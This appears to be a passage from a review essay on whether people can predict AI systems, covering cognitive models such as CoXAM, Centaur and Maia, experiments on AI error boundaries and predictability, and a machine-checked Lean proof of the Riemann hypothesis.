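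The researchers' cognitive model, CoXAM, chooses among these strategies using an idea called computational rationality. According to this idea, people do about as well as they can given their limited time, memory and attention. An apparent error may then be a reasonable way to save effort. CoXAM gives each strategy *s* a value:

*V*(*s*) = *U*(*s*) − γ*T*(*s*)

The value of a strategy is *U* − γ*T*, where *U* is the probability that it gives the right answer, *T* is the time it takes in seconds, and γ is how much the person minds spending a second on it. For people who saw both kinds of explanation for wine, CoXAM estimated that following the rules would take 9.1 seconds and going by impressions of the weights would take 11.1. If the rules were right 72% of the time, the impressions were right 73% of the time, and γ were 0.01, the rules would have a value of 0.72 − 0.091 = 0.629 and the impressions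 0.73 − 0.111 = 0.619, so the person would use the rules. Someone more patient, with a γ of 0.001, would go by impressions. In the real results, impressions were also slightly more accurate, and CoXAM mostly chose the rules because they were faster.

The time a decision takes depends partly on how clear the evidence is, because CoXAM treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence for one answer or the other. When an explanation shows weights, CoXAM measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of the individual contributions. If three measurements contribute 3, 1 and 1, they all agree and the strength is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. If they contribute 3, −1 and −1, the strength is only 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, so the decision takes longer and is more likely to be wrong. CoXAM also estimates one second for each number a person reads and two seconds for each calculation.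 When the explanation is out of sight, CoXAM retrieves the weights or rules from a memory based on ACT-R, the architecture that Trafton and colleagues adapted for their robots.

A small neural network learns by trial and error which strategy has the highest value. The researchers first trained it on other datasets so that it would start with rough estimates of each strategy's value, as a person might.

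### Rules, weights or both

The main study had 340 participants, who saw rules, weights or a mixture of the two for either wine or mushrooms. Each person predicted the classifier's output for 40 cases and then tried to change it for 40 more. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others. The researchers found three clear differences between rules and weights:

| Task | Data | Rules | Weights |
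|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 79% | 66% |
| Forward simulation, explanation hidden | Wine | 64% | 72% |
| Counterfactual simulation | Wine | 27% | 44% |

Neither rules nor weights were better overall. Rules suited the mushrooms, whose features combine in less regular ways, but people had trouble remembering the rules. When the rules were hidden, accuracy fell from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wine. People who had seen weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, and those who had seen both rules and weights were also no less accurate from memory.

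None of these scores is high. The researchers chose cases where the explanation agreed with the classifier 90% of the time, so someone who followed the explanation perfectly would have scored 90% on forward simulation. Having three weights or six, or a smaller or larger tree, made no significant difference, which is surprising for a theory about limited memory.

CoXAM's estimates of each group's average accuracy were typically off by 1.8 percentage points on forward simulation and 5.5 points on counterfactual simulation. It also predicted individual answers better than the simpler programs on every comparison except BIC, where lower is better, for people who saw rules about mushrooms. There, a program that followed the displayed tree and made occasional random slips scored 47.1, compared with 52.5 for CoXAM. When a display is easy to follow, a designer may not need a theory of how people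 reason to predict what they will do with it.

On the counterfactual task, CoXAM predicted which feature people would change better than a baseline that assumed they chose the features most important to the classifier. This lead is uncertain because the BIC figures for this task include no penalty for CoXAM's three settings. With the usual penalty, the baseline would score better in four of the six comparisons. However, one of the settings affects only how far the model predicts people will move a feature, and if only the other two were penalized, CoXAM would still score better in all six.

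For wine, CoXAM was right 73% of the time when it used impressions of the weights and 48% when it used rough arithmetic, so a tutorial could encourage wine users to notice which measurements matter and discourage them from multiplying. For mushrooms, arithmetic was more accurate, at 63% compared with 53%. CoXAM also estimated that people with rules repeated an earlier change on about 43% of counterfactual trials, which was quick but seldom worked.

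Some of the failures happened because the tree only approximated the classifier. Moving a wine's measurement just past a threshold in the tree often left the classifier's rating unchanged. CoXAM succeeded more often when it moved the measurement further past the threshold. Designers could use the display to advise people to do the same, or look for a more accurate tree.

### Has a simulated reader led to a better explanation?

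None of these papers reports that researchers redesigned an explanation using one of the three models and then showed that it helped new people. Rawshan and colleagues suggest tutorials, prompts to think about particular features, and ways to choose how many features to show, but they say designers must test any such idea on real users. They also warn that a designer who optimises explanations for the simulated reader's score could neglect anything it leaves out, such as whether people trust the system appropriately.

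*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) simplifies explanations to reduce the mental effort of reading them. It starts with a line chart for each feature and estimates effort by counting the visual chunks in each chart. It then smooths some curves and replaces others with a single weight, making the explanation easier to read than the full set of curves and more accurate than weights alone. *Incremental XAI* (2024) objects that such methods simplify one explanation at a time and ignore people's ability to build up knowledge over several.

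Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) came closest to a full test in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*. Their simulated reader was much simpler than CoAX. It rounded numbers, could learn only a very short set of rules, and in one version looked at only the two largest attributions. The researchers used it to compare four kinds of feature attribution, which differed in how many features they showed and how much they changed from one case to the next. Which kind worked best for the simulated reader depended on the task. For instance, attributions that stayed stable between similar cases were best for counterfactual simulation, because they showed the overall trend.

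The researchers tested these predictions on 156 people, who used the attributions to diagnose imaginary aliens. Of the 17 differences the simulated reader predicted, 7 held for all participants together and 13 held for the better-performing half. None went significantly in the opposite direction. This suggests that even a crude simulated reader can help designers decide which explanations to test first, although it may describe people who work out a good strategy better than people who don't. With only about 10 people in each group, the study could easily have missed real differences. But the researchers also deliberately included test cases on which the simulated reader had shown a difference, which made the predictions more likely to succeed.

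The predictions about limited attention did worst. Nofshin and colleagues expected people under time pressure to do better with attributions that showed fewer features, but none of the five differences they predicted under time pressure held for participants as a whole. They think time pressure affected people more than it affected the simulated reader. This matters for CoXAM because it relies heavily on a penalty for time spent, and Rawshan and colleagues did not test it under different time limits.

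Results from a simulated reader can also suggest that an explanation isn't worth testing on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) introduced simulated readers that learn a task from data, without any theory of human thinking. When *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this method to real fraud detection, the simulated reader did no better with any of three kinds of explanation than with none. An explanation that doesn't help a program with a perfect memory probably won't help people either.

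Designers can also improve explanations without simulating anyone. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first interviewed nine people about a program that scored credit applications. The participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation did not contain, they often made up an answer without realising it. For example, some treated the shape of a curve as evidence of how important a feature was. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct this. The researchers therefore built a chatbot that points out when an explanation can't answer a user's question, says why, and offers one that can. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that the explanation did not support.

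CoAX also started with interviews, which revealed the mistaken strategy of looking only at importance scores. The model added estimates of how common each strategy was and how much it reduced accuracy. These could help a designer decide which misreading to fix first, but Xuan and colleagues fixed one without such estimates.

### What these programs leave out

CoAX and CoXAM have so far reproduced how people behave with small tables that have five or six features and two possible answers. The participants were also unusually attentive, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded 165 people from the CoAX study and 300 from the CoXAM study for failing questions about how the display worked. Neither model describes the excluded people, who may be the ones who most need a better explanation.

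The programs also have little to do with Johnson-Laird's theory. The 2022 theory depends on projection and similarity, while CoAX and CoXAM depend on what people remember, what they pay attention to and how long they are willing to think. None of them builds models of possibilities or leaves out what is false. Computational rationality might explain why people often stop after one mental model, since looking for another takes effort, but CoXAM has no strategy for stopping after one model or for looking for another.

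As a result, none of them could predict that most readers would draw the wrong conclusion about acetic acid from the wine message modelled on the king-and-ace problem. Johnson-Laird's program could, but it does not predict whether people will remember a set of weights or ignore a row of importance scores. A designer would need both kinds of simulated reader to test a display with written conditions and attribution bars, and nobody has yet shown how to combine the two kinds.

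## Third view: set theories of human reasoning aside

Supporters of the third view think designers should not rely on theories of human reasoning at all. Some argue that the theories predict people's answers too poorly, and that a program can instead learn how people behave from records of what they do. Others argue that a machine doesn't have to resemble its users or allow for their errors, as long as its own mistakes follow a simple pattern or a computer can check its answers.

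### Choosing between theories

A designer who wants to use a theory of reasoning first has to choose one, and psychologists have proposed at least twelve for syllogisms alone. The main rivals to Johnson-Laird's theory are mental logic and probabilistic accounts.

According to mental logic, the mind contains rules that depend only on the form of a sentence. One rule leads from "it is hot or humid" and "it is not hot" to "it is humid", without any model of the weather. People make mistakes when they lack a rule, fail to apply it or misread a sentence. According to probabilistic accounts, people try to judge what is likely, often by rules of thumb, rather than work out what must be true.

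The theories can agree about what people will conclude and disagree about why. Take the earlier syllogism, "all of the architects are bankers, and some of the bankers are not chefs." Each theory has its own explanation of why people wrongly conclude that some of the architects are not chefs:

- In mental model theory, they stop at their first model and don't look for a counterexample.
- In the Probability Heuristics Model, by the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, people rank statements by how informative they are, from "all" down through "some" and "no" to "some … not". Their conclusion takes the form of the less informative premise, which here is "some … not". Another rule of thumb puts the architects first.
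- In mental logic, no valid rule leads to this conclusion, so they have probably misread a premise. If they took "all of the architects are bankers" to mean that architects and bankers are the same people, the conclusion would follow.

A designer would need a different remedy for each case. Someone who stopped at one model may need a hint that there is another, and someone using rules of thumb may need a reminder that the conclusion has to be certain. Someone who misread the premise needs a clearer one, such as "all of the architects are bankers, but so are some other people".

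Illusory inferences are a reason to prefer Johnson-Laird's theory, because a mental logic that contains only valid rules cannot easily explain why so many people choose the ace in the king-and-ace problem. But the erotetic theory, in which people reason by trying to answer questions, also predicts these illusions.

### Predicting individual answers

A 2012 review compared how well the theories predicted common answers to syllogisms, meaning those that at least 16% of people gave. Most theories were right 71–84% of the time. Predicting one person's answers is much harder. Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2019), in *Predictive Modeling of Individual Human Cognition*, tested seven theories on this task with CCOBRA, a software framework for comparing programs with individual people. They used data from 139 people, who had each chosen one of nine responses to each of the 64 syllogisms. To predict each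 person's answers, a program could learn from the other 138 people.

| Method | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 11% |
| Probability Heuristics Model | 20% |
| Atmosphere theory | 25% |
| Mental model theory | 25% |
| PSYCOP, a version of mental logic | 29% |
| Verbal Models, the best of the seven theories | 34% |
| Most common answer among the other people | 44% |
| Best neural network | 48% |

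Always predicting the most common answer did better than every theory. Mental model theory did about as well as the atmosphere theory, in which people just match their conclusion to the general character of the premises. For example, they conclude "some … not" whenever one premise contains "some" and one contains "not".

Riesterer and colleagues acknowledge that the test put the theories at a disadvantage. They took each theory's predictions from a fixed table in the 2012 review. These tables give the same predictions for everyone, and a table can list several conclusions for a syllogism when a person gives only one.

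In *Do Models Capture Individuals?*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020) adjusted two of the theories to each person. They tried 14,641 combinations of settings for mReasoner, the program based on mental model theory, and every combination for the Probability Heuristics Model. This raised the programs' accuracy by 6 and 8 percentage points, to between 40% and 50%. Only the Probability Heuristics Model was more accurate than predicting the most common answer. These scores are generous because the researchers used the same answers to choose the settings and to score the programs.

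The settings also gave little information about some aspects of people's thinking. For example, mReasoner's atypicality setting controls how complete its mental models are. Riesterer and colleagues tried eleven values for it, and on average nearly five matched a person equally well, so a designer could not use it to find out which readers build incomplete models.

Todorovikj, Brand and Ragni (2023), in *Preferred Mental Models in Syllogistic Reasoning*, looked at people's mental models more directly. They gave 200 people premises such as "all triangles are green" and "no shapes that are marked with a diamond are green", and asked them to create ten shapes that fitted. The same people later chose conclusions from the same premises. The shapes fitted the premises 82% of the time, but only 31% of the conclusions were right, and accuracy on one task did not correlate with accuracy on the other.

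This result is weaker evidence against mental model theory than it looks, because the theory already holds that people can start with a correct model and still reach a wrong conclusion if they don't look for a counterexample. The participants may also have ignored their shapes when they chose a conclusion, as Todorovikj and colleagues point out. But the result means that helping readers picture a situation correctly may not be enough for them to draw the right conclusion.

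### How much is there to predict?

Even the neural network was wrong about half the time, so perhaps no model could do much better. In *Uncovering the Data-Related Limits of Human Reasoning Research*, Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2020) tried recommender systems, which predict a person's answers from those of similar people. These beat the theories but were not significantly better than predicting the most common answer.

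To find out why, the researchers created 256 artificial reasoners who followed known strategies, then replaced some of their answers with random ones. The recommender systems did worse as the number of random answers increased. By this measure, nearly half of the real answers were indistinguishable from random ones. Some people may have been guessing, but the same result could occur if people used many different strategies and the data contained too little information to tell them apart.

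Later work suggests that the differences between people are partly stable. Bombach, Lakshmanan and Ragni (2026), in *Response Variability and Stability in Human Reasoning*, analysed the answers of 100 people who solved all 64 syllogisms twice, a week apart. On a measure of how much two sets of answers differ, people's answers were about 9.0 from their own earlier answers and 11.5 from someone else's. People therefore have fairly stable ways of reasoning that current theories mostly fail to capture. Bombach and colleagues write that developing a general theory of how people solve syllogisms "remains an open problem".

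Defenders of the theories can reasonably reply that the most common answer is known only after many people have answered the same question. A designer with a new message has no such data, but can use a theory to predict responses from the wording alone. Johnson-Laird's program identified illusory inferences before anyone had tested them on people. The designer of a message for thousands of readers also mainly needs to know which misreading will be common, not which readers will make it.

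This reply works best for strong and specific errors, such as choosing the ace. It doesn't help much with ordinary syllogisms, where decades-old theories still do worse than a simple count of answers. CoAX, which models how people read explanations, also had only a mixed advantage over standard machine-learning methods once the researchers accounted for its number of adjustable settings.

### Learning behaviour from data

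A designer might therefore skip the theories and train a program on what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, and wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained extra parameters, equal to 0.15% of the model, to predict those choices.

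They compared the result, called Centaur, with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models. The scores are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
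| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made. The cognitive models' score of 0.56 corresponds to about 57%. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all but one of the familiar experiments. Some of its lead may come from the setup of the comparison, because the researchers gave each cognitive model the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from their earlier choices.

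The last row matters most for mental model theory, which was designed to explain logical reasoning. Binz and colleagues left logical reasoning out of the training data to see whether Centaur could generalise to it. Centaur predicted people's answers to questions based on a law school entrance test better than Llama did. But the researchers had no suitable cognitive model to compare it with, so sceptics can't use this result to show that Centaur predicts reasoning better than a theory would.

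### What Centaur's critics say

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) explains that predicting someone's next choice is easier than imitating them from scratch. Suppose a person chooses the left-hand option ten times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses the right-hand option ten times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice will be right on 18 of the 19 choices after the first. But if the program had to make the choices itself, it would never switch.

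*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* tested Centaur on three tasks and found that it predicted people's choices well but behaved differently from people when it had to generate its own. Binz and colleagues had run a similar test, also on three tasks, and found that Centaur behaved much like people. Centaur may therefore imitate people well on some tasks but not others. This is a problem for using it as a simulated reader, because a new explanation has no earlier readers whose choices the model could follow. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) nevertheless suggests using such models in automated research to simulate people of a chosen age or with particular psychiatric symptoms.

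Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same kind of program could learn any data with regular patterns, even data that didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone could give the same score to a system that thinks and one that does not.

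A designer might not care, if the predictions are good enough. Suppose Centaur correctly predicted that readers of the wine message modelled on the king-and-ace problem would think the wine was low in acetic acid. The designer could try other wordings until Centaur predicted the right conclusion. Someone who knew that readers leave out what is false could write a message that states it, without this trial and error.

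Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to look for a theory. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products using positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This fitted the data better than the theories in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the new theory did not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings.

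The researchers therefore combined both strategies into one set of weights:

*w* = σ(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ)(1, 1, 1, 1)

The first list gives more weight to more reliable experts, the second weights all four equally, and σ sets the balance between them. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third most reliable like product B. If σ is 0.9, A scores 1 and B scores 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.875, so A is ahead. If σ is 0.5, B scores 1.375 and is ahead.

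This formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. On the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, it scored 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur and 181.7 for DeepSeek-R1's original suggestion. It is also short enough for a designer to understand. Centaur helped the researchers see what their theory was missing, which is a reason to use data to improve theories rather than abandon them.

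### Chess programs that predict human mistakes

Chess suits this approach because websites record millions of games. Most strong chess programs look for the best move, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) presents Maia, a set of programs that predict the move a person will make, even if it is a mistake. Maia adapts the design of AlphaZero, with a separate neural network trained on human games at each of nine skill levels, with ratings from 1100 to 1900.

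Each network was best at predicting the moves of players near its own level. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of those rated 1100. The best result from the conventional programs Stockfish and Leela, at any level, was also 46%. A later version, *Maia-2* (2024), uses a single network for all levels and learned from 169 million games.

Maia makes mistakes similar to people's without any theory of why people make them, but the similarity is incomplete. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), which is about human-machine teams and not Binz and colleagues' program, used Maia in place of a human team member. The researchers compared its moves with Leela's to look for known human biases. Maia preferred captures and checks, as people do, and made fewer moves at the sides of the board. But it did not avoid backward moves, which people tend to overlook.

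Researchers have also used Maia to train strong programs that suit weaker partners. In some forms of team chess, two partners share the moves without consulting each other. A strong program may choose a move that wins only if its partner's next move is perfect, and the partner may miss it. Programs trained to allow for a weaker partner did better in these team games than a conventional program that was stronger at ordinary chess. They had to predict their partner's mistakes but didn't have to make similar ones.

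If Maia predicts that a chess student will miss a winning move, the teacher still has to work out whether the student is overlooking a retreat, miscounting the pieces or following a rule from a beginners' book. Ideas about how players think may also improve the predictions. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a move, and reports a 25% improvement with a method that represents players' behaviour more directly.

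### Mistakes that are simple but not human

Centaur and Maia are still attempts to predict people. Other sceptics think designers should work on the machine's mistakes instead. People can learn when to distrust a machine if its failures are simple and consistent, even if no person would fail in the same way.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this idea. Users form their own idea of an AI system's error boundary, based on the features they can see, and use it to decide when to override the AI. Bansal and colleagues focus on two properties of the boundary:

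- Parsimony is how simple the boundary is to describe. A hospital system that is wrong only about older patients with high blood pressure has a simpler boundary than one that is also wrong about younger patients with low blood pressure.
- Stochasticity is how unreliable the pattern is. If the hospital system is wrong about only some older patients with high blood pressure, or occasionally wrong about other patients too, its boundary is more stochastic.

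In the experiment, online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The objects varied in features such as shape, size and colour, but the researchers chose at random which were defective, so workers could not judge for themselves. For each object, they could accept Marvin's advice or press a button that gave the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents when Marvin was right and lost 16 cents when it was wrong. Pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right.

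Under the same payments, a classifier's error boundary can matter more than its overall accuracy. Someone who accepted every rating from the wine classifier, which is right 79% of the time, would lose about 0.2 cents per wine. Someone who checked every rating would earn nothing. But someone who knew which ratings were wrong, and checked only those, would earn about 3.2 cents per wine.

Workers did learn which cases Marvin got wrong. One worker had a Marvin that was always wrong about small circles and right about everything else. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker stopped trusting Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. Eventually the worker realised colour did not matter and from then on made the best choice every time. People don't find small circles especially hard to judge, so projection would not have helped.

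Workers earned more when one combination of features described all of Marvin's mistakes than when it took two combinations, such as "red squares or small circles". They earned less when the objects had more features. Workers still improved with practice when the mistakes were somewhat random, with Marvin wrong about 85% of small circles and never wrong about anything else. But when Marvin was also wrong about 15% of the other objects, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them made the best choice.

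The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin is right about 85% of the other objects, accepting its advice earns only one cent on average, even for someone who knows the pattern, so workers had little to gain from learning it. The researchers also hired only 25 workers for each version and left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless ones. Some of the excluded workers may have been trying but failed to find the pattern.

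These experiments are good evidence that people can learn a pattern of mistakes that is nothing like their own. But the workers found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, and could afford to lose a few cents while learning. A doctor may not discover a wrong diagnosis for months, and mistakes made while learning harm patients. The doctor and the AI also each have information the other lacks. If the AI's mistakes depend on something missing from the doctor's screen, even a perfectly regular error boundary will look random to the doctor.

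Bansal and colleagues recommend that, when two systems are about equally accurate, developers choose the one with the simpler and more consistent error boundary. Developers also need to be careful with updates. The same group had earlier found that replacing an AI with a more accurate version could make people's decisions worse, because the new version made mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

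Defenders of the theories can reply that "simple" here means simple for people, so a designer has to know something about people even if the machine doesn't have to be like one. Mental model theory predicts that people will find two possibilities, such as "red squares or small circles", harder to keep in mind than one, and the workers' results fit this prediction. A designer could count the conditions without any theory, but the theory might help when two descriptions have the same number of conditions and one is still harder to use.

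### Relying on a proof without following it

If a computer can catch every mistake, people may not need to learn where a machine goes wrong. The clearest example comes from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line. This has important consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was written entirely in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

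The proof is 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Yet a day after its release, the people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for confidence:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
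2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several checking programs, written by different people, accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original could not affect them. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes.

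None of these steps required anyone to know how Claude found the proof, or even why the proof works. A mathematician can now use the Riemann hypothesis in other work without following a single line of the proof. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the AI reasons like a person, or whether its reasoning could mislead human readers. If Claude had made a mistake anywhere in the 17 million lines, the checkers would have rejected the proof.

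### Is reliance enough?

Many mathematicians want understanding as well as reliable answers. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published two months before the proof, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. In the past, someone who solved a famous problem usually had a new idea, which others then discussed, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of answers will interrupt this process.

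Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already rely on a classification of certain algebraic structures whose proof covers thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI produces may take a "village" of mathematicians, which Nguyen does not see as necessarily a defect.

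Both sides therefore want people to understand the proof eventually. The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. Checking the proof makes understanding it less urgent, because people can trust the result in the meantime. But someone who wants to learn from the proof, adapt its methods or ask a better question still needs an explanation.

A checked proof also does not help anyone predict which problem Claude will solve next or what kind of mistake it will make in its next attempt. This hardly matters in mathematics, where a checker will reject the failures, but it can matter a great deal in other work.

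### Where checking runs out

A computer can check an answer only if someone can state exactly what would make it right. Nobody can do this for the quality of a wine, and a program can't prove that a diagnosis is correct from a patient's records alone. Many tasks can be checked only in part. A program can check that a schedule keeps two medicines at least four hours apart. But if the schedule should also keep a third medicine away from food, the program won't check for that unless someone has included the rule.

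Even in mathematics, a person has to read the statement of the theorem. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty or so lines that state what Alpöge's code proves, including some related results. Machine checking has reduced the human task from following 17 million lines to understanding about twenty. But no machine can tell whether these lines mean what mathematicians intend, and people can still misread them. In some of them, a small change to an inequality would produce a different and false claim.

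Defenders of the theories can argue that they are useful here, because some misreadings are predictable. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a night rota and specifies that exactly one of these conditions must hold each night: "a surgeon or an anaesthetist is on call, or both", and "a nurse or an anaesthetist is on call, or both". This has the same structure as the king-and-ace problem. Most readers will probably think the rule makes an anaesthetist likely to be on call, but it forbids one. The AI could produce a rota with no anaesthetist on any night, and a checker would correctly approve it. The hospital could use mental model theory to spot the problem with the wording before anyone ran the checker.

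## Is a machine that thinks or fails like a person easier to predict?

The three views differ most directly on whether a machine is easier to predict when it resembles people. Those who argue from likeness think it is, because people can use their own reasoning to predict the machine's. Sceptics can point to Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which workers learned to predict an AI's mistakes on small circles, which no person would find hard. Both sides can find support in recent experiments, partly because they compare different kinds of likeness and have people predict different things.

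The wine classifier could share a concept with its users without reasoning as they do or making the same mistakes. For example, a neural network might accurately rank wines by how vinegary most people would find them, using calculations that don't resemble how people taste wine.

Users may want to predict which rating the classifier will give, or whether that rating will be right. Suppose there are only two grades, and a taster and the classifier each grade 80% of bottles correctly. If they make the same mistakes, the taster can predict every rating by giving their own grade. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of bottles (64% that both get right and 4% that both get wrong). Either way, a taster who trusts their own grades will expect the classifier to be right every time, and will be wrong about one bottle in five. Sharing mistakes makes the ratings easier to predict,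 but it doesn't help users predict the failures unless they can tell which bottles are hard.

### An unfamiliar way of landing

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can predict an AI as well as they can predict a person who is equally good at the task. They used lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and participants guessed whether the landing would succeed. They earned money for correct guesses but got no feedback.

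The AI was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. In the recordings, it succeeded as often as the human operator, but it tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground until it was between them. People usually tried to steady the craft over the middle before descending. The table shows how often participants guessed correctly, depending on whether they knew which operator was flying.

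| Landings | AI | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, operator known | 62% | 70% |
| Failed, operator known | 54% | 66% |
| Successful, operator unknown | 59% | 66% |
| Failed, operator unknown | 58% | 66% |

Participants did worse on the AI than on the human operator in every row. About 60% of the landings succeeded, so always guessing "success" would have scored about 60%. Overall, participants scored slightly below that for the AI and about 67% for the human operator.

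The participants also didn't notice the difference. When Kandul and colleagues asked them how many guesses they had got right, they gave about the same number for both operators. This matters because a supervisor who thinks an AI is as predictable as a colleague has no reason to watch it more closely.

The result fits the argument from likeness, but we would also expect it if people predict familiar behaviour better. Participants had spent 30 rounds trying to land the craft as people do, and had seen only a few examples of other landings. A human pilot with an odd technique might have been just as hard to predict, and the AI might have become easier to predict if participants had found out after each landing whether their predictions were right. A cleaner test would compare two equally skilled AIs, only one of which behaves like a person. Programs such as Maia would make this possible in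 chess.

Participants who had landed more often themselves were no better at predicting either operator, although they were more confident. If people make these predictions by imagining themselves at the controls, we might expect better pilots to predict better, because they have more in common with a skilled operator. But this result is only weak evidence against the argument from likeness, because very few participants were good pilots. On average, participants landed successfully in 10.5% of their own attempts, and most never landed successfully.

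### Sharing a concept but not a process

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that a machine does not have to work like a person for people to predict it. In their theory, people can predict an algorithm if it meets three criteria, and can't if it fails any of them:

- It is available if the concept behind it comes readily to mind in that setting. People expect a social media feed to favour popular posts, but not posts with many commas.
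- It is compact if people can treat what it does as a single idea. "Engagement" can be a single idea even though it covers likes, replies and views.
- It is aligned if it applies the concept as the person would. (This is narrower than the usual meaning of "alignment" in AI, which concerns a system's goals and values.)

To test the theory, the researchers built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Five met all the criteria and 20 failed at least one. Here are some examples:

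| What the algorithm puts first | Criterion it fails |
|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None |
| The most toxic posts, as rated by a neural network | None |
| Posts with the most first-person pronouns | Available |
| Posts with the highest value of likes minus twenty times retweets, divided by views | Compact |
| Posts with the most likes, after some posts have swapped places at random | Aligned |

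Each of the 1,250 participants studied a feed that one algorithm had ranked and tried to work out the rule. They practised on ten pairs of posts with feedback, then predicted which post would rank higher in 30 new pairs without feedback. They were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% of the time for the others; guessing would give 50%. Participants predicted even the hardest algorithm that met the criteria correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 62% for the easiest of the others.

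These results are good evidence that people can predict a machine that does not process information as they do. A neural network does not read an insult as a person does, but people predicted its toxicity rankings well. Hardly anyone worked out that another algorithm counted first-person pronouns, which anyone could do by hand. Participants mostly looked for things they already associated with social media or politics. Even when an algorithm did not use engagement, 44% of participants thought it did.

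A designer who wants a predictable machine might therefore do better to give it one familiar job and make sure it does it accurately than to copy the steps of human thought. This won't always be possible. "Good wine" is a familiar idea, but tasters disagree about which wines are good, so a classifier that matched one taster's judgements would surprise another.

### How much of this is true by definition?

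The third criterion nearly assumes the result. If an algorithm applies a concept exactly as a person would, anyone who has identified the concept can predict the algorithm by applying the concept themselves. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that this follows "by construction". The experiment can still show whether people identify the concept.

At the end of the study, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked. Those whose descriptions fully matched the real rule had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with an average of 55% for those who were completely wrong. Among people whose algorithm met all three criteria, 61% described the rule correctly or nearly so, compared with under 1% of the other participants.

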